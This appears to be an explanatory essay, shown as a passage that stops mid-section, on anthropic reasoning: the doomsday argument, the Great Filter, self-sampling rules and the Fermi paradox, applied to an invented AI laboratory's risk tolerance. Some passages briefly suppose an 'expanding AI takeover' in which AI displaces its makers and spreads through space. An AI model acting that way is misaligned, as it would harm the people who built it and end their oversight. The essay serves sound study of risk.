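# Anthropic evidence about failed civilizations and caution in AI development

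## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions about the world from the fact that one exists as an observer at a particular place and time. "Anthropic" here means "concerning observers" and doesn't refer to the AI company. Since the 1980s, philosophers and astronomers have used such reasoning to ask how common life is, and some are pessimistic about how long civilizations like ours tend to last. Their unusual evidence consists of our place in the order of all human births (the basis of the "doomsday argument"), the absence of any visible civilization in the sky, and the fact that life on Earth has survived until now.

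Recent writers have tied this evidence to artificial intelligence. The astronomer Michael Garrett asked in The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact* (2024) whether AI could be the obstacle that keeps most life from ever becoming a spacefaring civilization. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) reaches a similar suspicion from evolutionary biology. It argues that general intelligence appears to be the only biological strategy that threatens the survival of the species that has it, and that an artificial version might go from new capability to catastrophe much faster. The paper acknowledges that its appeal to our failure to detect other civilizations is speculative. If the suspicion is right, though, facts about distant dead planets bear on how carefully people should build AI.

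### A laboratory and a warning

Suppose an AI laboratory is about to start a large training run. After testing earlier models and the safeguards around them, its safety staff put the chance that the run leads to a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, which is the laboratory's risk estimate. The managers decided long ago to refuse anything riskier than 1 in 100, which is their risk tolerance. (Both numbers are invented.) By its own standard, the laboratory may go ahead. Then an adviser who reads a lot of astronomy tells the managers that civilizations at our stage almost always fail.

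The adviser's warning that 999 civilizations in 1,000 fail covers civilizations in general, over a span that could run to a million years, and doesn't specify why they fail. Since the staff's estimate covers only one run, the managers would be too quick to conclude that the true risk is 999 in 1,000 and that the staff have blundered. They would also be too quick to ignore the adviser for never having looked at the model. A general fact can bear on a particular case, as the death rate for an operation bears on a patient the surgeon has already examined. How much the warning bears on this run depends on how anyone could know it is true, and on whether it would be just as true if AI were harmless.

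### Failures that nobody has seen

The adviser uses "past civilizational failure" to cover two things. The fall of Rome is not an example of either, because it left many people alive to write about it.

One idea is that civilizations elsewhere may have failed. Astronomers have found no ruins of them. They see stars and planets that look unaltered, and some infer that any civilization that might have altered them died out first.

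The other is catastrophe on Earth that would have left no observers. If an asteroid had sterilized the planet two billion years ago, no one would exist to find the crater. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that estimates based on the historical record systematically understate how often such events happen. Its title is now the name for the set of past catastrophes that we could not have observed because they would have prevented our existence.

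The anthropic shadow is an extreme case of an observer selection effect, a limit on what anyone can observe that arises because some outcomes leave no observers. Such effects are usually compared to a fishing net. If the holes are six inches wide, we learn little from a catch of large fish about how many small ones live in the pond. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, supposes that the maker designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The wide holes are then evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though the net could never have caught one. So even when we could not have observed an outcome, we have to consider what our evidence makes probable. Thomas concludes that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks.

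Nobody has observed a failure of either kind, so the adviser's "almost always" comes from an argument rather than a count of cases, and it can be no more certain than that argument.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, where the odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

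posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds that a hypothesis is true before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

In *Bayesian Updating*, an MIT course reading, Orloff and Bloom (2014) work through a medical case with rough figures. About 1 person in 15,000 has Marfan syndrome, a disease of connective tissue. About 70% of people with the syndrome have at least one of a group of eye problems, compared with 7% of everyone else. The Bayes factor for an eye problem is therefore 70/7, or 10. Finding one raises a patient's odds of having the syndrome from about 1:15,000 to about 1:1,500. Although the evidence is strong, the patient still very probably does not have the syndrome, because the prior odds were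 so low.

A second symptom can multiply the odds again. Orloff and Bloom suppose that 90% of people with the syndrome, and 10% of people without it, can wrap a hand around the opposite wrist so that the thumb covers the little fingernail. That gives a factor of 9. The two signs together give a combined factor of 90, which raises the probability of the syndrome to about 6 in 1,000. Multiplying the factors is valid only if the two signs are independent both among people with the syndrome and among people without it. This condition matters for anthropic evidence because birth order, the empty sky and our survival all involve the fact that we exist. Someone who multiplies a factor for each may be counting that fact three times.

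A Bayes factor below 1 counts against the hypothesis, and a factor of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Evidence that a hypothesis predicts therefore gives it no support when the evidence would be equally likely if the hypothesis were false.

### The Great Filter

The adviser's warning goes back to *The Great Filter*, an essay by the economist Robin Hanson (1998). Hanson observed that life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and that a few willing colonists are enough to fill a new one, even if everybody else prefers to stay at home. A civilization able to travel between stars should therefore spread too, and within a million years or so it should be rebuilding its surroundings in ways that outsiders could see. Yet the physics of lifeless matter accounts very well for everything astronomers observe. Hanson concluded that nothing among the billion trillion stars in our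 past universe has yet made it all the way from dead matter to lasting expansion.

Hanson set out that path in nine steps: the right star system, self-reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled bodies, tool-using animals with big brains, "where we are now," and a "colonization explosion." Biologists have plausible stories in which the early steps are not especially hard, and technological optimists have a plausible story about the last step. If all these stories were true, the sky would be full of visible civilizations, so at least one story must be wrong. The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever makes it extremely rare for a planet to produce a civilization that spreads visibly through space.

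An early filter lies before humanity's present stage, and a late filter lies after it. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) gives the emergence of life and of many-celled organisms as candidates for an early filter, and technological self-destruction as a candidate for a late one. Every discovery that the early steps were easy implies that more of the filter lies ahead of us, so Hanson thought that evidence of extraterrestrial life would probably be bad news. He wrote that if most of the filter lies ahead, humanity might protect its ecosystems even if doing so substantially slowed economic growth, take special care with risky physics experiments, and build refuges where a few people could outlast a disaster.

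Verendel and Häggström (2016), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, write N for the number of planets in the observable universe that could support life, p for the chance that a given one produces a civilization at our stage, and q for the chance that such a civilization goes on to become visible across the universe. The expected number of visible civilizations is N × p × q. We see none, which suggests that this product is not very large. Since N is huge, p × q must be very small. An early filter would make p small, and a late filter would make q small.

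q differs from the chance of survival because it counts a civilization as a success only if it becomes visible. A civilization that lives contentedly around its own star for a billion years without becoming visible counts as a failure. An expanding AI takeover, in which AI displaces its makers and then spreads through space, counts as a success, even though the makers would probably consider it a failure. Hanson's list of plausible star travelers includes machine intelligences.

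### One person or two

We see all this evidence only because we exist, and there is no agreed rule for taking that into account. Such a rule is called a sampling rule. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the main ones with a coin toss in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of the 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. Depending on the result, it creates either one person, in Room 1, or two people, one in Room 1 and one in Room 2. The rooms are dark, and everyone in them knows how the experiment works. If you find yourself in one of the rooms, how likely is it that you are the only person in the world?

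Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were randomly drawn from the observers in your reference class who actually exist. The reference class is the set from which you are drawn, and for now it contains everyone in the experiment. *Anthropic decision theory* (Armstrong, 2011) explains why SSA doesn't change the coin's probabilities. An observer first gives each possible world its ordinary probability, and the random draw then determines only which person in that world the observer is. The chance that you are alone is therefore 1/2. The remaining 1/2 is split equally between the two people in the two-person world, so you have a 1/4 chance of being each of them, as the reference entry *Self-sampling assumption* shows for the same coin.

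The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) weights a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers who could be you if it is true. In the coin example, there are three possible people, one in the first world and two in the second, and each has the same chance of existing. The companion entry *Self-indication assumption* therefore gives each a 1/3 probability of being you. Two of the three live in the second world, so that world is twice as likely as the first.

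Now somebody switches on a light and you see that you are in Room 1. This was certain if you are alone, and had a chance of one half if there are two of you, so under either rule the Bayes factor is 2 in favor of your being alone. The odds that you are alone rise from 1:1 to 2:1 under SSA, and from 1:2 to 1:1 under SIA.

| What you know | Chance that you are alone, under SSA | Chance that you are alone, under SIA |
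|---|---|---|
| Only that you exist | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| That you are in Room 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The doomsday argument builds on the reasoning in the second row. An early place in the order of human births plays much the same role in it as Room 1 does under SSA. Under SIA, the two adjustments cancel.

Applying SSA also requires deciding who belongs in the reference class. Bostrom asks what would happen if the machine put a rock in Room 2 instead of a second person. You could not have been the rock, so learning that you are in Room 1 gives you no new information, and the chance stays at 1/2 instead of rising to 2/3. What you should believe about the coin therefore depends on what might be in a room you know you are not in. The reference class clearly includes ordinary humans and excludes rocks, but Bostrom lists doubtful cases such as chimpanzees, Neanderthals, people who have never thought about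 SSA, and superintelligent computers.

No sampling rule is generally accepted, and new ones keep appearing. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose one that multiplies the probability that a particular person exists by the probability that a random draw would then pick that person. In the coin case, a second occupant doubles the first probability and halves the second, so the odds stay even until the light goes on. Any estimate of how often civilizations fail that is based on our own existence has to be reported with the rule used to produce it.

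### When a fact about civilizations is evidence about AI

The managers need to know whether a given fact is more probable if AI development is dangerous than if it is safe. "Dangerous" can mean, roughly, that civilizations that build advanced AI often fail because of it. If the fact is equally probable either way, its Bayes factor is 1 and it gives the laboratory no reason to change anything, however grim it sounds.

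In the invented example, the estimated risk from this run is 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999, and the laboratory's limit is 1 in 100, or odds of 1 to 99. A Bayes factor of a little over 10, applied directly to the estimate, would take it past the limit. Applying the factor directly is generous, because a fact that made it ten times more likely that AI eventually ruins most civilizations would not make this run ten times more likely to cause the ruin. A different system could cause it a century from now.

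Many late filters fail the test. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes that intelligent species invent contraception and then dwindle away. If nearly all of them do so before they can expand, the adviser's warning is true, but we would see no other civilizations whether or not AI is dangerous. Dougan even takes this absence as reassurance that machines will probably never become conscious and will stop working once their makers are gone, because otherwise we would see them colonizing the galaxy. Garrett, however, suspects that AI is the reason we see no other civilizations.

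## What our place in the order of births shows

Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far, so anyone alive today has a birth rank (a position in the order of all human births) of around 100 billion. The doomsday argument treats that number as evidence about how many people are still to come. If the argument works, the adviser can give the managers a reason for alarm that doesn't depend on astronomical observations or knowledge of other planets.

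### The Carter-Leslie argument

The physicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first but did not publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie set it out in print in 1989. Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, explains the reasoning with two urns that look the same. One holds ten balls and the other a million, both sets numbered from 1. You pick an urn by tossing a coin, draw one ball at random and get number 7. The chance of drawing that ball was 1 in 10 from the small urn and 1 in a million from the large one, so you should be about 99.999% sure that you have the small urn.

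Under SSA, your birth rank is like the number on the ball. Let T be the total number of humans who will ever live, and r your own rank. If you reason as though you were a random draw from all T humans, every rank from 1 to T is equally probable:

probability of having rank r, if the total is T = 1/T

The probability is zero if T is smaller than r, because then nobody has that rank. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, compares two possible totals, 200 billion and 200 trillion. A rank near 100 billion is possible under both. Any particular rank has a probability of 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large, so the Bayes factor is 1,000 in favor of the small total.

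Suppose the managers, having thought about wars, diseases and AI, give the small total a prior probability of 1%, or odds of 1:99. Taking birth rank into account changes the odds to 1,000:99, a probability of about 91%. Bostrom starts from 5% and arrives at 98%. Even someone who started at 1 in 1,000 would end up at about one half.

The small total in this example leaves 100 billion births to come, which would take about 700 years at the current rate of some 140 million a year, so it does not imply an imminent catastrophe. The large total would take about 1.4 million years to reach. The example uses two totals only for simplicity. SSA divides the weight on every possible total by that total, so for any two totals large enough to include us, it shifts weight toward the smaller.

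Bostrom reports that Leslie insisted the argument only shifts probabilities, so someone who was extremely confident of a long future may still be fairly confident afterwards. Leslie also thought that people could improve their prospects, and hoped the argument would make them more willing to disarm, watch for meteors and take care with high-energy physics experiments.

The step most open to doubt is the random draw. In the urn example, someone draws a ball and holds it before learning its number. Nobody has ever been in that position about their own place in history. Bostrom tries to construct such a case with a person who learns that humanity is probably one of a million intelligent species, and who therefore has no idea of their rank among all observers. The attempt fails because this person still knows their rank among humans and can refuse to treat all human ranks as equally likely. Bostrom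 wrote that the many published objections had not refuted the argument, but he thought that it fails in the end. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues more broadly that people can be rational without holding probabilities of this kind.

### Gott's interval

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached a similar conclusion independently. Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, assumes only that you are a random intelligent observer. Suppose you come across something that has a beginning and an end. If there is nothing special about the moment when you see it, that moment has a 95% chance of falling outside the first and last 2.5% of the thing's life. At the early edge of the stretch between, 1/40 of its life is over and 39/40 remains, so its future is 39 times as long as its past. At the late edge, its future is 1/39 as long as its past. Hence, with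 95% probability:

past duration ÷ 39 < future duration < past duration × 39

Our species is about 200,000 years old, which gives it between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

The answer depends heavily on whether one counts years or births. Gott also applied the rule to births. As Olum reports, a figure of 70 billion births so far gives between 1.8 billion and 2.7 trillion still to come, and at present rates humanity would reach the upper limit within 19,000 years. Counting births instead of years lowers the upper limit on how long humanity will last by a factor of about 400. Bostrom considers births the right unit under SSA, because population growth means that most people so far have lived late in our history.

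The Carter-Leslie argument gives a factor for updating a prior probability, which the user must supply. Gott's rule makes a forecast without using a prior, and Bostrom regards this as a crucial flaw. For example, Stonehenge has stood for nearly 4,000 years, so Gott's rule puts the lower limit on its remaining life at about a century. But a terrorist who plans to blow it up tonight with a truckload of explosives has reason to expect it to fall much sooner.

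Gott later added a "vague" prior proportional to 1/T, which treats every tenfold range of totals as equally probable. Multiplying it by 1/T, the probability of our birth rank given a total of T, produces a distribution proportional to 1/T². If our birth rank is r, the chance that the total exceeds some number M is then r/M. Benétreau-Dupin (2018), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, restates the result as a 95% chance that the total will be less than 20 times the number of people who have lived so far, or 2 trillion for a rank of 100 billion. Benétreau-Dupin also shows that the argument still produces a forecast if we assume that we arrived at the very start of human history, rather than that we are typical, so much of the forecast must come from the prior. Benétreau-Dupin would represent real ignorance with a set of conflicting priors, and argues that the puzzle then disappears.

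Olum finds the vague prior unreasonable for any ordinary thing. Its probabilities can add up to 1 only if it has a cutoff, and Gott once suggested an upper limit of 10 to the power 5,000,000 years. With that limit, the prior gives the newly built Berlin Wall a one-in-a-million chance of lasting between one year and 100,000 years.

Gott's rule has a track record. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, followed the 313 world leaders who were in power on the day the 1993 paper came out. The 95% interval was right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one case undecided. Of 44 New York plays and musicals, 40 had closed by then, and the interval was right for all 40. Olum checked two decades of Broadway openings and found that the rule does worse for very new shows. In one case it gave a 97.5% chance of closing within 156 days, but the true figure was 78%.

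A rule that is right for 95% of leaders can still predict poorly for a leader whose term ends on a known date. Gott accepts that better data give narrower estimates, but replies that we have no such data on other intelligent species. He is right about that, but the managers have test results for their own models, and the rule gives them no reason to ignore those results.

### How SIA cancels the factor

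The standard reply to the Carter-Leslie argument is that you have to take account of existing at all before you take account of your rank. Under SIA, a total of T humans gets extra weight in proportion to T, because it contains that many people who could be you. The rank then brings in the factor 1/T:

final weight on total T = prior × T × 1/T = prior

In the managers' example, the prior odds for the small total are 1:99. The large total contains 1,000 times as many people, so under SIA the odds become 1:99,000. Taking the birth rank into account multiplies the odds by 1,000, which returns them to 1:99, a probability of 1%. The philosopher Dennis Dieks first raised this objection, and Olum shows that the cancellation is exact for any totals that include your rank.

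Olum illustrates the disagreement with a thought experiment. An experimenter tosses a coin and then fills either ten or 1,000 numbered rooms with people chosen at random from a large pool. Being chosen suggests that there are 1,000 rooms, since you were a hundred times as likely to be chosen in that case. Finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms brings the odds back to even. In a second version, the experimenter guarantees you a place however the coin lands. Being chosen is then no evidence, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms makes it 99% likely that there are only ten. The doomsday argument works if our existence is like the guaranteed place. Olum thinks it is not, because only a few people can have had such a guarantee, whereas everyone who exists is in the same position as you.

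He also imagines a gambler about to throw fair dice, who will spend any winnings on founding space colonies. If the doomsday argument is sound, she should expect to lose more often than the normal odds for fair dice imply, because a win would make her one of the earliest members of an enormous population. Most people would rather use the normal odds.

The newer rule of Brewer and colleagues keeps the factor 1/T, though they describe its effect on very large totals as mild. The same birth rank can therefore give a Bayes factor of 1,000 or of 1, depending on the choice of rule, which no fact about AI can settle.

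### A forecast of 0.2% a year

*Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson 2016) offers a version of the doomsday argument meant to survive SIA. Each civilization is an urn and each observer is a ball, and the balls in each urn are numbered from 1. Someone mixes the balls from all the urns together and draws one, numbered r. The problem is to infer how many balls were in its urn.

Simpson holds the total number of observers fixed and lets the number of civilizations vary. For example, 200 million trillion observers could make up a million civilizations of 200 trillion people each, or a billion civilizations of 200 billion each. Each civilization contains exactly one person whose birth rank is 100 billion, so the second arrangement has 1,000 times as many people in our position. This is the same factor of 1,000 as before, but SIA cannot cancel it here because both arrangements contain the same number of observers.

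To get a forecast, Simpson assumes that the sizes of civilizations follow a Pareto distribution, a long-tailed curve also used for city populations, and puts a scale-free prior on the smallest size. The chance that humanity's total number of births exceeds M is then r/M, where r is the number of births so far, as in Gott's version. With 100 billion births so far and 140 million a year, the chance that the last birth comes within the next year is 0.14%. Simpson allows the number of past births to be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, which raises the chance to about 0.17%, close to the 0.2% a year that the paper reports. Simpson also gives a 13% chance that humanity will not survive the century.

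The immunity to SIA depends on what we hold fixed. If we instead fix the number of civilizations at a million, then a million people have our rank whether civilizations stop at 200 billion people or at 200 trillion, and under SIA the factor falls back to 1. This second comparison seems more natural. The number of planets that produce civilizations depends on stars, chemistry and evolution, which operate before a civilization begins, so there is no obvious reason for civilizations to be rarer in a universe where they last longer.

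The forecast also needs a prior with no built-in scale. *The Doomsday Argument, Consciousness and Many Worlds* agrees with Olum that SIA cancels the shift for any prior whose probabilities add up to 1, but argues that it doesn't do so for Gott's vague prior. Without a scale, Eastmond says, nobody can claim that the chance of being born grows with the size of the population. Even if that is right, the forecast holds only for people who know nothing about how long humanity might last. Olum suspects that our real prospects have two peaks, which a scale-free prior lacks: we may well ruin ourselves fairly soon, but if we don't, we will probably spread through the galaxy and last a very long time.

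Finally, the 0.2% depends on the birth rate, unlike any physical danger. If births fell by half, the yearly risk would too, even with the same missiles, viruses and computers. If we count years instead of births, the same formula puts next year's risk at about 1 in 200,000. Simpson accepts that very long lives and few births would remove any significant limit on the species' future, unless the right things to count are moments of experience. The managers should not treat 0.2% as a background rate of catastrophe to which they add the risk from their training run.

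### Universal doomsday

SSA itself gives a milder result if there are many civilizations. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006), in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, argue from the theory of cosmic inflation that the universe contains infinitely many. Under SSA, you are then a random draw from the people in all of them. Before considering your birth rank, you should expect to be in a long-lived civilization, because most people are. Your early rank exactly cancels this expectation, so our civilization's chance of lasting equals the fraction of civilizations that last. The same cancellation happens under SIA, but here the extra people actually exist.

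Our birth rank is still evidence about what fraction of civilizations die young. If many civilizations grew huge, nearly everyone would live late in one of them, and people as early as us would be very unusual. We would be common if almost all civilizations died young. In *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, Gerig (2012) corrected a detail of the earlier calculation, arguing that the evidence should shift our confidence among theories about how common short-lived civilizations are. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) then worked out the consequences in *Universal Doomsday*.

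Let f be the fraction of civilizations that become long-lived. (It is close to q, the chance that a civilization like ours goes on to expand visibly, but f depends on population and not on visibility.) Let R be the number of people in a long-lived civilization divided by the number in a short-lived one. The probability that a random person is as early as we are is:

1 ÷ (1 + f × (R − 1))

If no civilizations are long-lived (f = 0), everyone is born as early as we are. If 1% are long-lived and each of those has a million times as many people as a short-lived one (R = 1,000,000), only about 1 person in 10,000 is born this early.

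A uniform prior treats every value of f between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so our chance of long-term survival starts at 50%. After the update it is about 1 divided by the natural logarithm of R, or 7% when R is a million. The Carter-Leslie argument would reduce the same 50% to one in a million, because it allows for only two possibilities, that every civilization survives or that none does. The uniform prior also covers universes in which, say, 5% survive. Our early rank is 20 times as probable in such a universe as in one where all survive, and we still have some chance of surviving there.

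The result becomes worse if civilizations have to get through several independent threats. Gerig and colleagues give each threat its own uniform prior. When R is a million, their formula leads to these chances of survival:

| Number of threats | Before considering birth rank | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7% |
| 2 | 25% | 1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.2% |

They also tried priors in which half of all civilizations survive each threat but the number of threats is unknown. Two such priors gave nearly the same chance of survival before the update. After it, the chance was about 2% under the prior that treats large numbers of threats as extremely improbable, and about 4 in a million under the one in which their probability falls more slowly. "Milder" is therefore a fair description only for some priors. If a prior gives a small probability to almost every civilization failing, the update can multiply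 that probability by as much as R, so the answer is determined by an opinion about the far end of the prior, which hardly anyone has good grounds for.

SIA cancels this argument too. Gerig and colleagues say they disagree among themselves about SIA, and they present their results as conditional on rejecting it.

Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin distinguish dangers to Earth alone from dangers to civilizations in general. Our birth rank is no reason to think it more likely that an asteroid is on course for Earth. But if planetary systems generally form with more asteroids than we realize, civilizations everywhere are at risk, and under SSA our birth rank is a reason to think this more likely. By the same reasoning, the adviser could use the argument to suggest that advanced AI is hard for anyone to control, but it would be no evidence that this laboratory has careless staff.

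### The argument from importance

In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen replaces birth rank with importance. He measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference that any act open to them would make to the value of human history, so someone who could have prevented a catastrophe but did nothing still counts as important. Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and others have held that humanity is in a short "time of perils", after which it will be either extinct or fairly safe, perhaps because it has spread to other planets. If so, people alive now can affect whether an immense future happens, and hardly anyone after them will have that much power.

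Suppose that the total number of humans will be either 100 billion or 100 trillion, and that only the 10 billion who live during the time of perils are as important as we are. A random human then has a 1 in 10 chance of being this important if the total is small, and a 1 in 10,000 chance if it is large. The Bayes factor is 1,000 in favor of the small total, so a 5% prior for it becomes 98%, just as it did with birth rank.

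Mogensen accepts that the argument from birth rank fails but thinks that the argument from importance survives. You know that you are here, now, in a position that exactly one person occupies whichever total is right. In Mogensen's account, this knowledge already offsets the extra weight that SIA gives to large populations. It also implies that anyone who will exist only if the total is large comes after you, so your exact birth rank adds no further evidence. It does not imply that you are important, so Mogensen concludes that your importance is new evidence and that none of SIA's extra weight remains to offset it.

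The paper's own round numbers count against that last step. All 10 billion important people are among the first 100 billion, whichever total is right. If you already know that you are among the first 100 billion, your chance of being important is 1 in 10 either way. Learning that you are important then has a Bayes factor of 1, so it gives you no further evidence about how long humanity will last. Someone who rejects SIA should therefore not multiply the factor for importance by the factor for birth rank, since both come from the fact that we live early.

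The argument makes it improbable both that humanity will have a long future and that we have great influence over it. A reader who accepts this can still expect a long future by denying that we have much influence. The world's problems may be so large, and its institutions so slow, that nothing we do changes the odds. Mogensen leans toward this answer without being sure of it, and compares us, on this view, to a herd of triceratops watching the asteroid come down. The managers might find this only partly comforting, because a long future would be less improbable only if their caution or carelessness made almost no difference to it.

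### Causes, dates and successors

Suppose the managers accept SSA, ignore the possibility of other civilizations and apply the full factor of 1,000. They still need other evidence to determine what would cause a small total. If half of their 1% prior for a small total came from AI and half from everything else, the factor raises both halves equally, and each ends up at about 45%. If AI made up only a tenth of the 1%, it ends up at about 9%. In both cases, AI's share of the total risk stays the same as in the prior, whether or not that share was correct.

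The argument gives no date either, because it concerns the number of births, not years. Another 100 billion births would take about 700 years at the present rate, but 100,000 years at a million births a year. Bostrom notes that even within Gott's limits, humanity could survive for millions of years if the population were much smaller or people lived much longer.

A small number of human births also doesn't have to mean extinction without successors. Leslie was flexible about which descendants to count, and thought the reference class could be chosen to suit the question. He also saw little chance that machines would take over human thought within the next few centuries. Bostrom replied in 2002 that many people in the field expected machines with human-level thought before 2050. If the reference class contains only humans, the total is small whether we die out without successors, an AI takes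 over and expands, or our descendants gladly turn themselves into something else and flourish for a billion years. Our birth rank therefore supports all three futures equally. If the class also includes successors, and they are numerous, the total is enormous and the same birth rank counts against the two futures that contain them.

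## What the empty sky shows by itself

The adviser got a Bayes factor of either 1,000 or 1 from our birth rank, depending on the sampling rule. We can treat the empty sky as an ordinary observation, without any rule about which observer we might have been.

### How small the product must be

Suppose that each of N suitable planets independently has a chance p × q of producing a visible civilization. The chance that none of them does is then:

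probability of an empty sky = (1 − p × q)^N ≈ e^(−N × p × q)

If the expected number of visible civilizations, N × p × q, is 1, the chance of an empty sky is 37%. If it is 5, the chance is below 1%, and if it is 100, about 4 in 10⁴⁴. An empty sky is therefore strong evidence against any combination of p and q that makes the product much larger than 1. But we can't infer from it which of the remaining combinations is right, because an empty sky is almost certain whenever the product is far below 1.

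*Where Are They?* (Bostrom, 2008) estimates that the observable universe has about 10²² stars. Let p be the chance that a suitable planet produces a civilization at our stage, and q the chance that such a civilization then spreads where we could see it. If there are about as many suitable planets as stars, the empty sky implies that p × q can't be much more than 10⁻²². Suppose that p is 10⁻⁵, so that 10¹⁷ civilizations have reached our stage. Even if 99% of them destroyed themselves, 10¹⁵ would be left to spread. Bostrom concludes that a filter that comes after our stage has to stop virtually every civilization. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates because some civilizations would be lucky enough to escape them. Collapses like Rome's are also poor candidates because they only cause delay, and some planets are billions of years older than ours, while self-copying probes traveling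 at 1% of the speed of light could settle the galaxy in about 20 million years. Bostrom's best candidate is a technology that nearly every advanced civilization discovers and that ruins nearly all of them.

The filter could also be spread over many steps. Hanson suggests about nine hard biological steps, plus having the right sort of planet at the start and not destroying ourselves at the end. If each of these eleven steps had a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of passing them all would be 10⁻²², which is low enough to explain the silence. But we would still have only a 1 in 100 chance of passing the last step.

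### Why life on Mars would be bad news

Bostrom hopes that Mars turns out to be sterile because, as Hanson points out, easy early steps leave more of the filter ahead of us. If life arose twice in one solar system, it must have arisen millions of times across the galaxy, so its origin could not be the hard step. If Mars had only microbes, the hard step could still be a later one in our past, such as the evolution of the complex cell, which happened only once as far as we know. Finding a fossil vertebrate would leave very few such steps, and Bostrom thinks it would be by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper's front page.

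The Martian life would have to be independent of ours. Hanson points out that if life began on one planet and spread to the other, we would know little more than we do now.

Hanson went further in *Seeing ANYTHING Other Than Huge-Civ Is Bad News*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, arguing that even alien probes in our skies would be bad news. Some people would find them hopeful because they would show that somebody had got well past our stage. But such aliens would still not have remade anything on an astronomical scale, so the obstacle would lie above their level and therefore ahead of us. Hanson thinks the only encouraging discovery would be a huge, visible civilization.

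Bostrom says that in the search for extraterrestrial life no news is good news, while Hanson says in his post that it is bad news when a closer look at the universe still finds it dead. Both can be right, because the implications depend on what astronomers fail to find. Finding no microbes, or no civilizations like ours, suggests that p is small, which allows q to be large. Finding no civilizations that have rebuilt galaxies suggests that p × q is small, which is evidence against a large q.

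### A worked example

Let N be 10²², and suppose that p is either 10⁻³⁰ or 10⁻⁵ and q is either 0.5 or 10⁻²⁰.

| p | q | Expected visible civilizations | Chance of an empty sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³⁰ | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | Almost 100% |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁸ | Almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | Effectively zero |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.001 | 99.9% |

Silence rules out only the combination in which both numbers are high. Suppose the managers give the low q a prior probability of 1%, consider the two values of p equally likely, and treat p and q as independent. If q is low, silence is almost certain. If q is high, silence requires the low p, which has probability one half. The Bayes factor is therefore 2, and credence in the low q rises from 1% to about 2%.

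Now suppose the managers are 99% sure of the high p, perhaps because a biologist has persuaded them that life and intelligence arise easily. If q is high, silence has a probability of only 1%. The Bayes factor is then about 100, which raises the same 1% prior to about 50%.

In this example, the Bayes factor is roughly 1 divided by the prior probability of an early filter strong enough to explain the silence by itself. The adviser can't claim a large Bayes factor from the empty sky without first showing that such a filter is improbable, which is a question for biologists.

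A discovery on Mars would also change the probability of the low q by changing the probability of the low p. We again start from even odds on p, and assume that half of the credence in the low p rests on the origin of life being hard and half on some later step being hard. Finding microbes that arose independently of life on Earth would remove half of that credence, and the low q would then have a probability of about 3% instead of 2%. A fossil that removed 99% of the credence in the low p would raise the probability of the low q to about 50%.

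Even then, q could be low without extinction. Hanson mentions that travel between stars may be effectively impossible even for machines, in which case we would probably survive but be unlikely to leave the solar system. The example also leaves out that the low p makes even one civilization improbable among 10²² planets. Whether our own existence is evidence against such a low p depends on the sampling rule.

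### Which priors make Mars bad news

Verendel and Häggström found that whether a Bayesian analysis supports the Mars argument depends critically on the choice of prior.

If p and q are independent in the prior, Hanson and Bostrom are always right about the direction of the effect. Silence is stronger evidence against a large q when p is larger, so evidence that raises the estimate of p must lower the estimate of q, though the size of the drop varies enormously. Suppose someone has separate uniform priors for p and q. Before looking at the sky, their average estimate of q is 50%. With N at 10²², silence reduces it to about 2%. Learning that p is at least 10⁻⁵ then reduces it to about one in a billion billion.

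A uniform prior on p amounts to a strong assumption about biology, although it sounds neutral. It assigns only a one-in-a-million probability to p being below one in a million, so it almost rules out an early filter before we consider the evidence.

The conclusion of the Mars argument can also reverse if some unknown feature of nature makes p and q rise and fall together. In the extreme case where they are equal, the silence implies that both are below about 10⁻¹¹. Finding life on Mars would then raise our estimates of both toward that limit, which would be good news, though our chances would remain very poor. Nobody has shown that p and q are linked so tightly, and a weaker link might not reverse the conclusion. But the usual statement of the Mars argument assumes that they are independent without saying so.

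### Dissolving the paradox

People often call the lack of any sign of other civilizations the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was. It seems paradoxical only to someone who expected other civilizations. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that this expectation came from mishandling uncertainty.

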